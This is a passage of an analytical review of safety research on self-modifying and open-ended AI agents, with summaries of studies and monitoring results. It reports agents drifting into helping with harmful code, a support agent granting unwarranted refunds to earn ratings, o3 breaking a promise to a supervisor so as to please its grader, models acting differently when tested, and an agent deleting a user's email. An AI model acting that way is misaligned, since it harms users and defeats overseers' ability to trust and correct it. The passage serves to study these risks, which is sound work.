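Controlled studies give firmer evidence of drift than these incidents do. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents before and after they had modified themselves. One coding agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it had learned. The same underlying model refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes and 54.4% with them in its prompt. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of the effect may come from putting any long coding advice in the prompt, because the comparison prompt had no notes.

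Drift can be gradual or sudden. Models gradually became less safe over 200 steps of training on problems they had set themselves. A customer-service agent that remembered past cases stayed stable until round 60 of 100, then abruptly got worse. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The size of the change is uncertain because Shao and colleagues tested this agent on only ten queries at a time, but an operator who approved it at round 50 would have had no warning.

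The changes can also look harmless on inspection. When an automatic optimiser reorganised how another coding agent worked, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure only generated three answers and chose among them, but it favoured detailed answers, which can do more damage when the request is harmful.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with a twin that could not modify itself, because a before-and-after comparison can't show that a particular failure came from something the agent changed. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to emails, calendars, medical records and finances. They first completed ordinary tasks, during which the self-modifying agents could respond to feedback by changing their instructions, memory or tools. Das and colleagues then switched off self-modification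 and tested both agents in each pair on new tasks, all of which could be completed safely.

| Result | Self-modifying agents | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Final tasks completed | 340 of 720 (47%) | 257 of 720 (36%) |
| Final safety tests failed | 316 of 720 (44%) | 0 of 720 |
| All candidate safety tests failed | 1,105 of 3,435 (32%) | 833 of 3,435 (24%) |

The zero is largely a result of the method. Das and colleagues started from tests that the twins passed, then had a program reword them up to five times to find versions that only the self-modifying agents would fail. The last row is a fairer comparison because it includes the versions that the program rejected, although these came from the same search. It suggests that self-modification raised the failure rate by about a third in these conditions, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary user would see a failure.

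The failures usually began with something useful. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked, although hiding them by default would have been safer. Other agents turned a request about one task into a rule for all future tasks, and the new rule often took priority over their original safety instructions.

### Learning to please the grader

A system can also retain all its instructions and still learn the wrong thing from feedback. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which looks the same as doing what people want as long as both lead to the same behaviour.

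In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of it on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, a grader rewards completing the task, while company leaders want honesty. In the other's, the preferences are swapped. Each set puts two parties in conflict because, in earlier trials with only one party's preference, models had inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

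In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from early and one from late in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise. The last column shows the difference in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, between the two rates, which the researchers use elsewhere because it doesn't shrink when rates are close to 0 or 100%.

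| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the belief that honesty pays accounted for most of the difference. The pattern also appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, company leaders or the law, while their choices between those other parties changed comparatively little.

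This evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and o3 is not an open-ended system. The same risk applies when a judge's scores train the model that makes the artefacts, as in the study that used a judge of scientific taste to train a model to propose research ideas. Correcting the judge would change the proposals, but the model might still be following the judge rather than the people it stands in for. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it seems.

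### Keeping guidance up to date

One remedy that Sheth and colleagues propose is to let the system explore only near behaviour known to be safe. This requires an assumption about how quickly harm can grow with distance. If it grows by at most $L$ per unit, an artefact at distance $d$ from one with known harm $h_0$ has harm of at most $h_0 + Ld$. It stays within the limit $\epsilon$ if

$$d \le \frac{\epsilon - h_0}{L}$$

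With a known harm of 0.2, a limit of 1 and $L = 0.4$, the search may go up to 2 units away. This could work for the speed of a robot's arm, because a slightly faster movement is usually only slightly more dangerous. It works badly for programs, because changing one character can turn a script that deletes duplicates into one that deletes everything. $L$ is then so large that the permitted distance is almost zero.

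The restriction also affects novelty. If the set of known safe artefacts never grows, the search eventually runs out of new things to make. If every artefact that passes a safety test becomes a new starting point, the search can move any distance in small steps, but one wrong test result can admit a whole region of unsafe artefacts. A limit on how much more complex each artefact may be has a similar weakness.

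Fixed rules don't require measuring distance, but they cover only the dangers someone has listed, and they must be out of the system's reach. In Yue's case, an email account that refused deletions without her approval would have protected her inbox even after the agent lost her instruction. The operators of the Darwin Gödel Machine likewise prevented its agents from altering the benchmark or the rules for storing new agents. But a rule limiting file edits would not have stopped the assistant that wrote an unsafe tool, since writing tools was part of its job.

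Renewed feedback can deal with dangers that nobody listed in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, give a mathematical reason why a system that learns only from its own output can't do without it. Let $\pi^*$ stand for human standards of safety and $\Theta_t$ for the state of the system after $t$ rounds. If each state depends only on the one before, then

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t)$$

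where $I$ is mutual information, so the system's information about those standards can never increase. They conclude that safety must decline in an isolated system that keeps evolving. The inequality alone doesn't prove this, because it also allows the information to stay the same. They add that a system trained on samples of its own output has nothing to maintain behaviour missing from the sample. For example, a precaution that appears in 1 of 1,000 outputs has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500. This makes decline plausible, and feedback from people can counter it because it brings in information from outside.

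The refund example suggests renewing feedback when the system changes, not only at fixed intervals. An operator who tested the agent every 50 rounds would have approved it at round 50 and found the problem at round 100, but a test after each important change to its memory might have caught the problem immediately. Repairs may also be incomplete. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. People's standards can also change during a long search, so newer feedback isn't necessarily better.

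Sheth and colleagues also suggest automated overseers that learn alongside the system, with monitors that need little compute passing suspicious cases to more capable ones. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool.

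About 41% of the outputs in that test were harmful. If only 1% were harmful, then out of 10,000 outputs the monitor would catch about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 960 safe ones, so roughly 93% of its alarms would be false. An overseer that keeps learning could improve on this, but it could also drift together with the system it watches. Operators could check for drift with a fixed set of known unsafe cases that neither the overseer nor the system trains on, although the set would become less relevant as the system changed.

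### The selective discovery test

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark to test whether an open-ended search can avoid dangerous artefacts altogether. The experimenter gives a MAP-Elites search two lists of niches. The search must find high-scoring artefacts for every niche on the first list without ever discovering one for any niche on the second. It can control which artefacts have descendants, and it might base that choice on the meanings of the niches. For instance, if the niches were kinds of picture and "rifle" were forbidden, it might avoid breeding from pictures of long metal objects.

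The word "ever" makes this much harder than filtering, because a filter can delete a forbidden picture after the system has made it, but here the search fails as soon as the picture exists. The same standard applies to a robot that could break itself during a trial. The search must therefore predict what a parent's offspring will be like, and it may have to give up a stepping stone whose other descendants would be valuable. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a simpler version, in which novelty search finds as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing one that hits a wall.

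A useful result would have to include how many desired niches the search filled, how many forbidden artefacts it made and how many more trials it needed than an unrestricted search. The number of forbidden artefacts means little alone, because a search that makes nothing gets a perfect safety score. Ecoffet and colleagues also ask what it would take to guarantee safety with a given level of confidence. By a standard statistical rule, if 3,000 independent trials produce no forbidden artefact, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But this assumes that future trials resemble past ones, and an open-ended search is meant to produce trials that differ from earlier ones.

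### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety "necessarily degrades the third". They call this trade-off structural, but they don't derive it from their definitions or put the three on a common scale. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew past 5,400 and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. These figures are consistent with a trade-off, but they are equally consistent with a project that didn't spend enough on security.

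The claim is easier to defend if people can check only a fixed number of artefacts a day. Suppose a system makes $s$ artefacts a day, a share $p$ of which is harmful, and people can check $c$ of them and remove every harmful one they find. On average, $(s-c)p$ harmful artefacts a day then get through. With 1,000 artefacts, 100 checks and a harmful share of 0.1%, that is 0.9 a day. Doubling the system's speed raises this to 1.9, and more novelty may raise $p$ as well. However, if a better method allowed 1,900 checks a day, the faster system would let through only 0.1 a day, so speed and safety would both have improved with novelty unchanged.

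So the trade-off probably holds for a system that already makes the best use of its safeguards, but most current systems are unlikely to do so. The weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three at once is more plausible. It supports Sheth and colleagues' practical advice to decide on the balance openly for each application. They accept more exploration and weaker guarantees in art and games than in drug discovery or robotics.

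### The dispute over deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety research must come before open-ended agents are deployed on a large scale. They want mandatory audits of sufficiently capable systems and tested safeguards in any system that companies deploy. They also write that the risks must be addressed "before further development", a much stricter demand, but elsewhere they say they don't want to constrain development broadly. The stricter demand would be hard to meet because some of these failures only appear when an agent runs for a long time or changes itself, so researchers need working systems to study. *Agents of Chaos* points out that evidence about agents that run continuously and can modify themselves is still limited.

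Some researchers see open-ended methods mainly as a way to make AI safer. A search for varied ways to make a model misbehave can find weaknesses that human testers would miss, and developers can then fix them. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is valuable, but argue that the same ability to produce surprising results also makes a deployed system's failures harder to predict. The two positions are compatible because the search can run in isolation, and people can decide what to do about its findings.

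Others hope that groups of agents will develop cooperative behaviour without being told to. Sheth and colleagues reply that agents can coordinate without being safe, and that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last in an open-ended one. The coding procedure that chose among three answers is a small example of coordination without safety. Its parts worked together as intended, but the result was less safe than a single answer.

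A more pessimistic objection is that constraints on open-ended systems may be unenforceable, or so restrictive that they would delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and colleagues answer that finding risks early preserves the benefits and makes a later overreaction by regulators less likely. Their answer addresses the concern about delay but not the one about enforcement, because knowing about a risk doesn't help if nothing can contain it. Some constraints are clearly enforceable, such as withholding permission to delete emails or switching off self-modification. But in experiments by Das and colleagues, agents that could not modify themselves completed 36% of the final tasks, compared with 47% for those that could.
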